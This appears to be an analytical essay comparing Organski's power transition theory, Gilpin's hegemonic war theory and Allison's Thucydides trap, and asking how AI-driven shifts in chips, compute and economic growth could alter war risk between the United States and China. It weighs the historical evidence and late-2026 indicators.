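# Power transition theory and the Thucydides trap in US–China AI competition

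## Three theories of why shifting power leads to war

Power transition theory, the theory of hegemonic war and the Thucydides trap are three accounts of why great powers go to war when their relative strength changes. Analysts have long applied them to the United States and China, and now ask what happens if artificial intelligence (AI) makes one of the two richer and better armed much faster than ordinary economic growth would. Do these theories predict war in that case?

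None of the three theories holds that shifting power always leads to war, and they differ on which country would start one. All three involve a ruling power and a rising power. The ruling power is the strongest state, and its preferences shape the existing international order, meaning the alliances, trade rules and borders that other states have to live with. The rising power is a state whose strength is growing faster than the ruling power's. Most writers treat the United States as the ruling power and China as the rising one, though a large American lead in AI could reverse the direction of the shift.

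### Power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the oldest of the three theories in a 1958 textbook, *World Politics*. He pictured the international order as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top. Below it are the great powers, some of which help run the order while others are potential rivals, then middle powers that matter in their own regions, and then all other states. The dominant state and its friends set the rules when they were strongest, so the rules tend to suit them.

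Organski divides power into three parts: population, economic productivity and political capacity, meaning a government's ability to hold a country together and put its resources to use. Population changes slowly, but the other two can change within a generation, mostly because of what happens inside a country. A populous state that industrialises under an effective government will eventually overtake smaller, richer ones, whatever alliances they form. Organski applied this reasoning to China when it was still poor. *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015) points out that he foresaw the country's rise nearly sixty years ahead but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

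Organski expected war to be more likely when two powers are close in strength, because each can believe that it would win. When one side is far stronger, it can get most of what it wants without fighting, and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. He was arguing against the older doctrine of the balance of power, which held that equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning. Rough equality of power is called parity, and later scholars in this tradition often set it at 80 to 120 per cent of the ruling power's capacity. Overtaking, the point at which the rising power's strength passes the ruling power's, falls within that range.

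In power transition theory, parity leads to war only if the rising power is also dissatisfied, meaning that it wants to change the rules of the international order and how the order distributes benefits. Organski's typical challenger is a latecomer that grew strong after others had already divided up the benefits. Both conditions matter because a dissatisfied state far below parity can do little to change the order, and a satisfied state at parity has little reason to fight.

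The second condition, dissatisfaction, is much harder to check than the first. Anyone can compare two countries' output, but a scholar who infers that a state was dissatisfied because it went to war can't then use dissatisfaction to explain the war. Later writers have instead looked for outward signs, such as a state's choice of allies or an unusual arms build-up. Measures of GDP or computing power can't show whether China wants to overturn the existing order or only to have a larger say in it.

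Organski changed his mind about when war was likely. In 1958 he expected the challenger to attack out of impatience before it had caught up, which is odd because a growing state would be stronger if it waited. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory statistically and concluded that the great wars came after the overtaking. That removes the first puzzle, but the same book summarises the theory as expecting the weaker side to attack, which is also puzzling because a challenger that has overtaken its rival is no longer the weaker side.

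Both versions nonetheless treat the rising power as the likely aggressor and the ruling power as mostly defending what it has. In a passage of *The War Ledger* reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, Organski and Kugler write that leaders fight to preserve power as well as to increase it. This hints at another possibility, since a state that fights to preserve its power might well be the ruling power. Organski made little of this possibility, but it is central to the next theory.

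### Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war

In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) borrowed his reasoning from economics. A state tries to change the international system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and it continues until the costs of further change would equal the benefits. The system is stable when no state expects a net benefit from changing it. Gilpin assumed that leaders act as if they made this calculation, without supposing that they actually do, just as economists assume of consumers and firms.

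Tension builds because states grow at different rates. Gilpin defines power as military, economic and technological capabilities. These shift constantly, while borders, rules, the division of labour in the world economy and the ranking of states by prestige stay roughly where the last great settlement left them. A gap opens between who governs the order and who holds the power. As forcing a change becomes easier for the rising state, the ruling state has to spend more to preserve the order, partly because its own techniques spread to competitors and erode its advantage.

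Gilpin gives the declining state two broad courses. It can raise more resources, by taxing its people, extracting tribute from others or, best of all, using what it has more efficiently through technical and organisational innovation. He is gloomy about the last of these, because vested interests resist reform and old institutions are rigid. Or it can bring down its costs, and here there are three ways to go about it:

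- It can weaken or destroy the challenger.
- It can expand to a frontier that is cheaper to defend.
- It can cut its commitments by withdrawing from exposed positions, sharing burdens with allies or making concessions to the rising power.

Gilpin cites Britain before 1914 as a successful case of retrenchment, or cutting back commitments. Britain gave way to the United States in a border dispute over Venezuela, allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, which freed it to concentrate on Germany. But retrenchment signals weakness, and Gilpin thinks declining powers seldom choose it.

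Destroying the challenger is a preventive attack, which uses force now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Gilpin calls it the "first and most attractive response to a society's decline", although three pages earlier he described raising more resources as the preferred solution. The two passages are hard to reconcile, unless he means that states would rather raise more resources and find force tempting once they cannot. As Gilpin reads the historical record, statesmen who believed they had to choose between decline and war have generally chosen war, and he thinks they soon lose control of it.

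A state attacks preemptively when it believes an assault is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. A preventive attack requires no imminent threat, only a declining state that, as Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains, prefers a destructive war on good terms today to peace on bad terms tomorrow. The terms are easy to confuse, and even Gilpin writes of "preemptive war" in a passage that plainly describes the preventive kind. The distinction matters for AI because a country that feared its rival's future systems would be thinking preventively, even if the rival had no plans to use them. The two sides cannot simply bargain their way out of this because of the commitment problem, which is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more.

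If nothing closes the gap, Gilpin expects a hegemonic war to decide which state or states will govern the system. Three conditions usually precede such a war. First, states run out of room to expand, so one side's gain increasingly becomes another's loss. Second, at least one great power comes to fear that its position will worsen with time. Third, people begin to lose control of events. The second condition is psychological, so it could arise before parity if a state believes a forecast of its decline.

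Gilpin does not always identify the declining state as the one that starts the war. He cites with approval a historian's claim that poorer cultures with growing economies have always attacked richer ones in decline, which seems much closer to Organski's view. He offers his framework as an explanation of how change happens, not as a law, and says that it cannot predict any particular war. Anyone who uses it to forecast what the United States and China will do has to add assumptions that Gilpin did not provide.

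### The Thucydides trap

The Thucydides trap is the best known of the three theories and also the loosest. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, presented it at length in *Destined for War* (2017). Xi Jinping has also used the phrase. He asked Donald Trump at their summit in May 2026 whether their countries could avoid the trap, and warned him about it again that September.

The argument about rising and ruling powers is Allison's, but the phrase is older than his use of it. Herman Wouk, an American novelist and veteran of the Second World War, used it in a lecture at the US Naval War College, *Sadness and Hope* (Wouk, 1980). He compared the Cold War with the hostility between Athens and Sparta after they had beaten Persia together. "How do we break out of this Thucydidean trap", he asked, meaning the old habits of rivalry carried on into a nuclear age. *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*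 (Misenheimer, 2019) traces the phrase in print no further back than a *New York Times* article of January 2011, which attributed it to Allison. Allison takes credit for coining it in Harvard GSAS's *Treading Thoughtfully Around Thucydides Trap*.

Graham Allison's theory of the Thucydides trap rests on a sentence by Thucydides, the Athenian who wrote a history of the Peloponnesian War in the fifth century BC. In the version that Allison quotes in his 2015 essay for the Belfer Center, *The Thucydides Trap*, war became inevitable because Athens was growing stronger and Sparta was afraid of it. Allison finds two drivers in this sentence. The rising power grows stronger and more confident, remembers past slights and wants arrangements that reflect its new weight. The ruling power, which thinks its own order made the other's rise possible, finds these demands ungrateful and threatening. In the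 Carnegie Council interview *Graham Allison on "Destined for War"* (2017), Allison described the first driver as an objective change in relative power and the second as a matter of perception, especially the ruling power's.

So far this resembles the other two theories, with more attention to feelings. Allison adds that an outside event can trigger the war. Frightened powers seek allies, and those allies' quarrels can draw them in. In his account, Sparta and Athens went to war after a conflict between two lesser cities, Corinth and Corcyra. Sparta felt bound to support Corinth, and Athens then felt bound to support Corcyra. The assassination of an Austrian archduke played the same role in 1914. Neither of the main rivals has to want the war, or even think it possible. On this account, a crisis over Taiwan or Korea that might pass in quieter times is dangerous mainly because relations between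 the United States and China are already strained.

One of Allison's examples shows how far his theory is from Organski's. In 1907 Eyre Crowe, a British official, wrote a memorandum on whether Britain should worry about Germany's conduct or its capabilities. According to the Belfer Center essay, Crowe decided that Britain should worry about capabilities, because a German navy supreme at sea would threaten it whatever Germany intended. Organski would have asked whether Germany was dissatisfied, but if Crowe was right, the answer hardly matters, because the ruling power will be afraid either way.

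Allison expects war if the American and Chinese governments carry on as usual, but he thinks they can avoid it through painful adjustments on both sides. He told the Carnegie Council that Thucydides exaggerated by calling war inevitable and meant that the odds were poor. Four of the 16 past rivalries Allison counts did not lead to war. Trade helps prevent war, and so do nuclear weapons, because neither country could destroy the other without being destroyed itself.

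Defense Priorities' *War is a choice, not a trap* (2022) criticizes Allison for treating the trap as escapable in some places and nearly irresistible in others. It also points out that the word "inevitable" comes largely from Richard Crawley's famous translation of Thucydides. In Jeremy Mynott's version, Athenian power frightened the Spartans "and so forced them into war", which leaves more room for decisions. The criticism is fair, but it applies more to the title of Allison's book than to the mechanism he describes. A rising power, the fear it causes and an unlucky crisis could raise the risk of war without making it certain, though the mechanism alone isn't enough to estimate by how much.

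### Who strikes first

The three theories agree that a shift in power is dangerous but disagree about who would start the war. Organski expects the rising power to attack to get a better deal. Gilpin thinks the declining power has the strongest motive to attack, because it wants to avoid a worse deal. Allison mostly doesn't single out either power, because in his account both sides stumble into war.

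These theories imply different risks from AI. If AI helps China catch up, Organski's theory places the danger in a Chinese challenge around the moment of overtaking, and only if China is dissatisfied. Gilpin's theory places it earlier and with the United States, while the United States still has the military advantage. If AI instead lets the United States pull away, Organski's theory implies that war becomes less likely, because the two countries are moving away from parity and back toward preponderance. On Gilpin's theory, this may be the more dangerous case, because China becomes the great power that expects its position to weaken. Allison's trap, as he words it, does not cover this case unless the two countries exchange roles.

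An attempt to stop a rival's rise does not have to begin with fighting, either. *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition* argues that nuclear weapons confine such contests to diplomacy, and that the United States has already started a preventive competition to halt and reverse China's rise. In Gilpin's theory, the same motive leads to war.

| Theory | Who is expected to strike first | When | What matters besides power |
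|---|---|---|---|
| Organski (1958) | The rising power | Near parity, before overtaking | Whether the rising power is dissatisfied |
| Organski and Kugler (1980) | The rising power | After overtaking | Whether the rising power is dissatisfied |
| Gilpin | Usually the declining power | While it still has the military advantage | The costs and benefits of change; room to expand; fear that time is running out |
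| Allison | Either, often drawn in by a third party | When a crisis breaks out during a rapid shift | Fear, pride, alliances and the quality of diplomacy |

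## What the historical record shows

If shifting power makes war more likely, great powers should have fought more often when their relative strength was changing than when it was stable. People who think history supports this prediction usually cite Organski and Kugler's 1980 statistical test or Allison's list of past rivalries.

### The test in *The War Ledger*

In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler tested power transition theory against the balance-of-power doctrine and collective security, the idea that peace lasts when all other states stand ready to act together against an aggressor. They took pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1975, split the years into periods of about two decades, measured each state's power by its gross national product, and looked at which pairs had fought a major war. Only four wars met their definition: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and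 the two world wars.

Their best-known result covers the "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place:

| Relative power of the pair | Cases without a major war | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, with overtaking | 5 | 5 |

Contenders fought only when one was overtaking the other, and even then in only half of the cases. Parity without overtaking was as peaceful as inequality, which counts against the view that parity itself is the danger. But the table covers only 20 cases, so recoding two or three would change the results considerably. The five cases of war also come from at most four wars, so the test counts at least one war more than once.

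Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, raised "very serious objections" to Organski and Kugler's test procedure and reran the analysis with different data and a method they thought more suitable. The link between overtaking and war held up at the 5 per cent level, meaning chance alone would produce so strong a pattern less than one time in 20. They also found the link among all the major powers, whereas Organski and Kugler had found it only among the contenders. This gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one measure of power, but it isn't fully independent evidence because both studies draw on largely the same wars.

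Whether China has already overtaken the United States depends on how power is measured. Many scholars now use the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines population, energy use, steel production and military strength. China has ranked ahead of the United States on that index since the 1990s, but the American economy is still larger at market exchange rates.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

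The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the 16 rivalries behind Allison's argument, 12 of which ended in war. The four peaceful ones are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s; Britain and the United States in the early twentieth century; the United States and the Soviet Union; and Britain and France with Germany since the 1990s.

Allison's team chose the cases by reading standard histories for accounts of a major rising power challenging a major ruling one. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, they used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements between accounts, and counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. They had no numerical test for whether a state was rising, because scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

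The file's count of 12 wars in 16 cases does not establish a 75 per cent chance of war between the United States and China, partly because the file has no comparison group. It contains only rivalries in which power was shifting, so it can't show whether great powers fought less when power was stable. European great powers fought each other often in these centuries, and some entries cover long periods. The entry for France and Britain runs from 1689 to 1763 and includes four wars.

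Allison's team replies to worries about selection that the case file isn't a sample, since it aims to include "the entire universe of cases". Uncertainty about which cases belong weakens this reply. MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, a review of Allison's book, notes that Allison was citing 11 wars in 15 cases in 2012 and 12 in 16 by 2015. Between a 2015 magazine article and the 2017 book, one peaceful case replaced another. The project's website also listed 14 candidates for a later phase, seven of which had led to war. Adding them all would lower the rate of war from 12 in 16 cases to 19 in 30, or 63 per cent.

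A group at New York University repeated Allison's exercise with the same question, method and literature and found 21 cases, according to NYU GSAS's *harvard v nyu*. The group set three aside because they were mainly about religion or dynastic succession, including the Hapsburgs against France, which Allison counts as a war. Allison's team made a similar judgement about Portugal and Castile, recording their rivalry as peaceful because it treats their war of 1475 to 1479 as a dispute over an inheritance.

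The cases also overlap, so the 16 of them hold less information than 16 independent trials would. The Second World War appears twice, once for Germany and once for Japan. Germany is the rising power in four cases, and the Hapsburgs appear in three, first as the rising power and then as the ruling one. Francis I of France sought an Ottoman alliance because he was losing to the Hapsburgs, so the second and third cases are partly the same struggle.

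Even which power was rising is open to dispute. The file's main entry for the First World War lists Germany as rising against Britain, but its text also describes a second rivalry, in which Russia was rising and Germany feared falling behind. In *Thucydides' Trap: Caveat Emptor* (2019), a commentary for RSIS, a graduate school in Singapore, the political scientist Steve Chan describes Germany's attacks on Russia in both world wars as preventive attacks by a stronger but declining power. He also sees the Russo-Japanese War as a war between two rising powers, and asks why Britain and France still count as ruling powers in 2017 when the United States does not for the wars it fought in Europe. Chan wrongly says that the file omits the Crimean War, which is its eighth case, but his other examples don't depend on that claim.

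Even if the 16 cases were a clean random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of war would run from about 48 to 93 per cent. And as *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* points out, the rate for a class of events isn't the probability of any one of them. An estimate for the United States and China would also have to account for how they differ from earlier rivals such as Hapsburg Spain. Allison seems to accept much of this. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania quotes a book appendix where Allison concedes that the data set is too small for statistical purposes.

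### Before and after 1945

Twelve of the 14 rivalries in the case file from before the end of the Second World War ended in war, and neither of the two later ones has. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation. If the four peaceful cases were scattered at random among the 16, the last two would both be peaceful only one time in 20, which gives some support to the idea that something changed. But anyone who chooses 1945 as the dividing line already knows where the peaceful cases fall, and the calculation treats overlapping cases as independent.

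Two cases are also too few to show that nuclear weapons prevented war. Most historians credit them with keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly, but the Belfer Center also lists the distance between the two countries, better reconnaissance and the limits on competition that both came to recognise. The Soviet Union also never overtook the United States economically, although a best-selling textbook of the 1960s projected that it would by the mid-1980s. The German case is an even weaker test because Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, chose not to build armed forces to match its economy and shares an American security guarantee with the two countries it was overtaking.

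Chan notes that Japan peacefully overtook Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and that China has since overtaken all four. Counting these cases would strengthen the impression that power transitions have become safer, but it wouldn't show why, since Japan rose without nuclear weapons. China also fought American troops in Korea when the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not. Organski and Kugler concluded that nuclear arsenals had changed much less than people assumed. The record since 1945 is too short and includes too many other changes to prove them wrong, but it isn't much evidence that they were right.

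### Did the shifts cause the wars?

A war that follows a power shift may have started for some other reason. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino made this point in *Lost in Transition* (2009), objecting that power transition scholars had rarely examined whether leaders who went to war had the motives the theory attributes to them. Data on national output can't show those motives. Their survey of European history found that power transitions were rare, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of war than its cause. The Franco-Prussian War shows how hard it can be to separate cause from result. France feared Prussia's growth before 1870, but the war united Germany and left it with the strongest army on the continent.

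Chan objects that the Thucydides trap attributes war to a single cause. It doesn't trace how a change in national strength alters particular leaders' decisions, and it leaves out domestic politics, alliances, arms races and repeated crises, all of which research has linked to war. He developed the argument in a 2020 book that also criticised power transition theory, and defenders of that theory responded in an *H-Diplo* discussion (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020). Tadeusz Kugler replied that in early power transition theory, transitions were when war was most likely, not what caused it. He argued that the theory had always given dissatisfaction as much weight as power, and that later work had already added status, alliances and domestic politics.

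This reply answers the objection, but any forecast then depends on how dissatisfied China is. J. Patrick Rhamey, who also defended the theory in that discussion, conceded that its scholars have not fully worked out how to measure dissatisfaction. Kugler and Chan disagree about China. Chan considers its aims limited and mostly regional, while Kugler points to its navy, growing nuclear arsenal and clashes with India.

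Another objection is that the evidence comes from too small a part of the world. For *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Xinru Ma and David Kang reviewed articles in leading journals and found that nearly all the cases came from Europe after the 1820s, with the rivalry between Britain and Germany the most studied. None came from East Asia before the late nineteenth century. In the East Asian history they examine, dynasties fell more often to trouble at home than to a rising neighbour. Misenheimer similarly objects that Allison's list omits well-documented older wars in China, Japan and the Middle East. Allison's team starts around 1500 because historians commonly date the modern state system from then. That is reasonable for studying the modern system but a poor basis for a general law. East Asian history is also a limited guide, because for long periods China was so much stronger than its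 neighbours that there were few cases in which one might have overtaken it.

Michael Beckley accepts that rising powers can be dangerous but disputes when. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that they have become aggressive when their growth stalled and they realised they would not catch up without drastic action. His examples include American expansion in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the Second World War and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. His argument would explain why a state might attack before it overtakes its rival, which puzzled readers of the first version of Organski's theory. If Beckley is right, a slowing China could be more dangerous than a fast-growing one. But the United States in 1898 and Russia in 2014 both attacked weaker countries, not the leading power, so they are better evidence that stalled powers become aggressive than that they start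 great-power wars. It is also much easier to identify a country's peak in hindsight.

### What Athens and Sparta fought over

The Peloponnesian War, which gave the trap its name, isn't in the file, and scholars dispute that case too. SupChina's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a hostile review of Allison's book, says that the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian had long ago shown that the Greek text contains no such trap, though "shown" may be too strong for a dispute about what a historian meant. Oxford Analytica's *IR theorists misrepresent Thucydides* says that Thucydides was telling the story of a war, not writing a handbook for statesmen.

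Misenheimer stresses that wars usually begin with a decision and that Thucydides gives several reasons for such decisions besides fear, including honour and interest. He quotes a speech in which Hermocrates of Syracuse says that fear keeps nobody out of a war if he "fancies there is anything to be gained by it."

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argues that Athens and Sparta were in balance and fought because each expected to win quickly. Sparta had the better army and Athens the better navy, so each could imagine a short war fought on its own terms. The Peloponnesian War lasted 27 years. If Rovner is right, whether either side believes it can win quickly matters more than which side is rising. His explanation and the one based on fear of a rising rival can both be true, since fear gives a state a reason to fight and confidence in a quick victory makes fighting seem worth the risk.

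### Where power shifts mattered

Some leaders did go to war because they feared a shift in power. In 1914 German planners expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one within three years. New railways would soon let Russia mobilise in two weeks, but the German war plan was based on Russia needing six. According to the Belfer Center, many German leaders favoured a preventive war while they could still win, which was one of the main reasons they backed Austria-Hungary after the assassination in Sarajevo.

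The path from the power shift to war in 1914 was indirect. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* argues that power transitions cause small wars more than big ones, and that the small wars grow when other disputes draw in more states. That fits 1914 well, as does the implication that the governments involved would not have started the small war had they foreseen the big one.

Britain before 1914 is perhaps the best evidence that a power shift is not enough to predict a war. It had two rising rivals. By 1914 Germany was making twice as much steel as Britain, and the United States about three times as much. Growth rates alone would have suggested a war with the United States. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, regretted that Britain hadn't intervened in the American Civil War to weaken the United States, and wrote that "two such chances are not given to a nation". Yet Britain gave way to the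 United States in one dispute after another and went to war with Germany, which was nearer, was building a fleet to rival Britain's and threatened to dominate the continent.

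## How AI could change the balance between the United States and China

AI models are a poorer guide to national power than steel output was in 1914. Steel was a fair guide because a country that made more of it could build more ships and guns, but an AI model adds nothing to a country's strength until firms, government offices or armed forces use it. The United States and China may differ more in how they use AI than in how well they build it.

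### From AI capability to national power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted on the American Political Science Association's site in August, argues that scholars too often treat AI as a single capability or industry. It contends that AI acts directly on Organski's three sources of power: population, productivity and political capacity. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate how large these effects are.

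AI could raise productivity, since a firm that automates some of its work can produce more with the same staff. It could either strengthen or weaken political capacity. AI might help a government collect taxes and plan better, but mass unemployment or a series of serious AI accidents would make a country harder to govern. Its effect on the value of a large population could matter most, because Organski based his forecast of China's rise largely on the size of its population. If AI systems can do much of the work that people now do, a country can add labour by adding chips. China's population, about four times that of the United States, would then be less of an advantage.

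Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, describes a paper by a team at OpenAI that drew on interviews with former US defence secretaries and national security advisers. The team argued that AI would affect international security mainly by changing the foundations of national power, and less through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. That seems plausible over decades, but a government can buy models and computing capacity for its military years before AI raises GDP. Anyone who compared only GDP would miss the resulting shift in military power. How much such an advantage would matter against a nuclear-armed state is a separate question.

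In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country's rise depends mainly on diffusion, the spread of a technology through its economy. A general-purpose technology such as electricity changes most industries, so the country that gains most is the one with enough trained people to put it to work everywhere. Ding thinks most writing on technology and power concentrates too much on the period when a technology is new. He argues against the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new industries early. This would give it a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from developing or adopting a technology first.

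*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on Ding's book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), discusses his evidence from earlier industrial revolutions. Britain mechanised quickly because it had many engineers with links to scientists and entrepreneurs. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States.

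Japan is an important case because leading-sector theory predicts the opposite result. But David Kang argues in the roundtable that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States, whereas China is. If he is right, slow diffusion may not be the reason Japan failed to catch up.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works better in hindsight. Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, and the gains take so long to arrive that a power transition begins decades before anyone can see it. AI might spread faster than electricity did. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also in the roundtable, ask whether AI is unusual because it replaces workers quickly enough to drive its own diffusion. An AI system that can write the software connecting it to a firm's records removes one cause of delay, but the firm still has to reorganise its work around the system.

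Ding's argument and the preprint's are compatible. AI could affect every source of power that Organski listed, but this could take many years, and the country that gains more might not be the one with the best laboratories.

### How unequal gains move the date of overtaking

An example shows how much depends on who gains from AI. Suppose the rising power's economy is 70 per cent as large as the ruling power's and grows by 4.5 per cent a year, while the ruling power's grows by 2 per cent. These are round numbers, not forecasts. The ratio between the two economies then rises each year by a factor of 1.045 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.0245, so the rising power catches up in ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln(1.0245) years, or about 15.

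| Extra annual growth from AI | Rising power's growth | Ruling power's growth | Years until overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 2% | About 15 |
| 3 points for the rising power alone | 7.5% | 2% | About 7 |
| 3 points for the ruling power alone | 4.5% | 5% | Never |
| 10 points for both | 14.5% | 12% | About 16 |

Explosive growth from AI brings a power transition closer only if the rising power gets more of it than the ruling power. If AI added ten percentage points to both countries' growth rates, the date of the transition would hardly change, even though the ruling power's economy would be about six times as large by then.

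AI could also shorten the period of parity. At the original growth rates, the rising power takes about 17 years to grow from 80 to 120 per cent of the ruling power's size. If AI adds three percentage points to the rising power's annual growth and none to the ruling power's, this takes less than eight years, which leaves both governments less time to adjust.

A temporary lead in AI postpones the transition, but only a lasting difference in growth can prevent it. If AI adds three percentage points to growth in both economies but reaches the ruling power five years earlier, the challenger overtakes it in about 21 years instead of 15.

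### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best publicly released proprietary models. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American proprietary model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag between open and closed models at about four months. These figures may understate the American lead, because laboratories may reach such scores earlier with models they haven't released.

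The gap in chips is much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its American competitor, Nvidia, would make about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip also has roughly a seventh of the computing performance of Nvidia's, so the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

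High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is the main bottleneck in China's production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China's disadvantage is smaller per dollar, at about 3.4 to 1 on paper, so it can partly make up for weaker chips by spending more, if it can get enough of them.

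US firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms around 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much computing it could support. The November estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

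The gap between the two countries looks much smaller when measured in electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 in China. But many data centres do little AI work, and Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, where data centres may wait years for grid connections. For now, China lacks the chips to make full use of this electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 170 megawatts of power for the site's computing equipment, which would use about 0.014% of China's electricity if it ran at full power all year. China's advantage will matter more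 if it gets many more chips or if American companies can't find power for theirs.

Adoption matters most in Ding's theory, and it is the hardest of these indicators to compare. Everlyn and colleagues count 345 million monthly users of Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but that figure doesn't measure how much more Chinese firms produce. Ding judged in 2024 that the United States was better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. The host of *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk interview with Ding, credits him with showing that China does much worse at diffusion than most accounts imply. Ding's judgement predates the current generation of cheap open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the best open model costs 60 per cent as much as the leading closed one. That could speed up adoption in China, although American firms can download the same models.

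The gap in models is only three months despite a twenty-five-fold gap in chip production, likely in part because matching a known result takes less computing than reaching it first. Companies also need computing capacity to answer users' requests, so China's shortage may slow adoption more than research. If so, the chip gap matters more for the balance of power than the closeness of the models suggests.

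### Mirrored strengths and shared dependence

In an October essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt (2026) describe two AI empires with nearly opposite strengths. The United States has the best chips and models and deep capital markets, but an ageing grid. China has cheap electricity, strong manufacturing and a state that directs investment, but lacks the most advanced chips. They suggest that the outcome may depend on who can pay for the contest, not on who first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They argue that a great power can rarely afford technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare spending all at once. Andrew Watt replies to the essay that debt isn't a crushing burden for a country that borrows in its own currency.

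One historical comparison is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. It was the most powerful ship afloat, but it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and so gave Germany a chance to compete. An American AI breakthrough that Chinese companies could match within months might similarly help China if it devalued older American military or industrial advantages that China would have needed decades to match.

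Both countries depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Nvidia relies on TSMC for its current chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 also contained TSMC silicon, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that silicon in 2026. A war that stopped production in Taiwan would therefore damage the American lead more than China's own chip industry. A summary of the essay by Ferguson and his co-authors on the Chinese news site Huxiu lists Taiwan's chips as a risk of war because nobody can yet replace TSMC.

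Cai (2025), in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, is more hopeful about interdependence. Cai accepts that AI intensifies competition for power, but argues that linked supply chains, shared security risks and cooperation among technical specialists restrain conflict. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition", in which neither side can risk pure confrontation.

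These ties may restrain both governments today, but both are trying to loosen them. The United States restricts chip exports to China, and Cai recommends that China strengthen its own technological capabilities. Dependence can also frighten a country that expects its rival to cut it off.

### Which state is declining

If China catches up, the United States is the declining state, as in the usual reading of the trap. China could catch up without a breakthrough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Faster adoption of AI across Chinese industry would act more slowly, with no single event for Washington to react to. In Gilpin's theory, the United States would then have the motive to act preventively, and it is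 already trying to slow China down. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that American chip export controls are primarily about advanced AI, not semiconductors themselves.

If the United States pulls away, China is the declining state, even if its economy keeps growing. In the example where AI helps only the ruling power, the rising power still grows by 4.5 per cent a year but falls from 70 to about 65 per cent of the ruling power's size over 15 years. China then has the preventive motive, which reverses the usual reading of the trap. A Chinese government that expected America's lead in chips to become a lasting lead in wealth and weapons would have a reason to act before that happened, and successful export controls would strengthen that reason. Organski's theory implies that this case is safer, but Beckley's argument about stalled rising powers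 implies that it is more dangerous.

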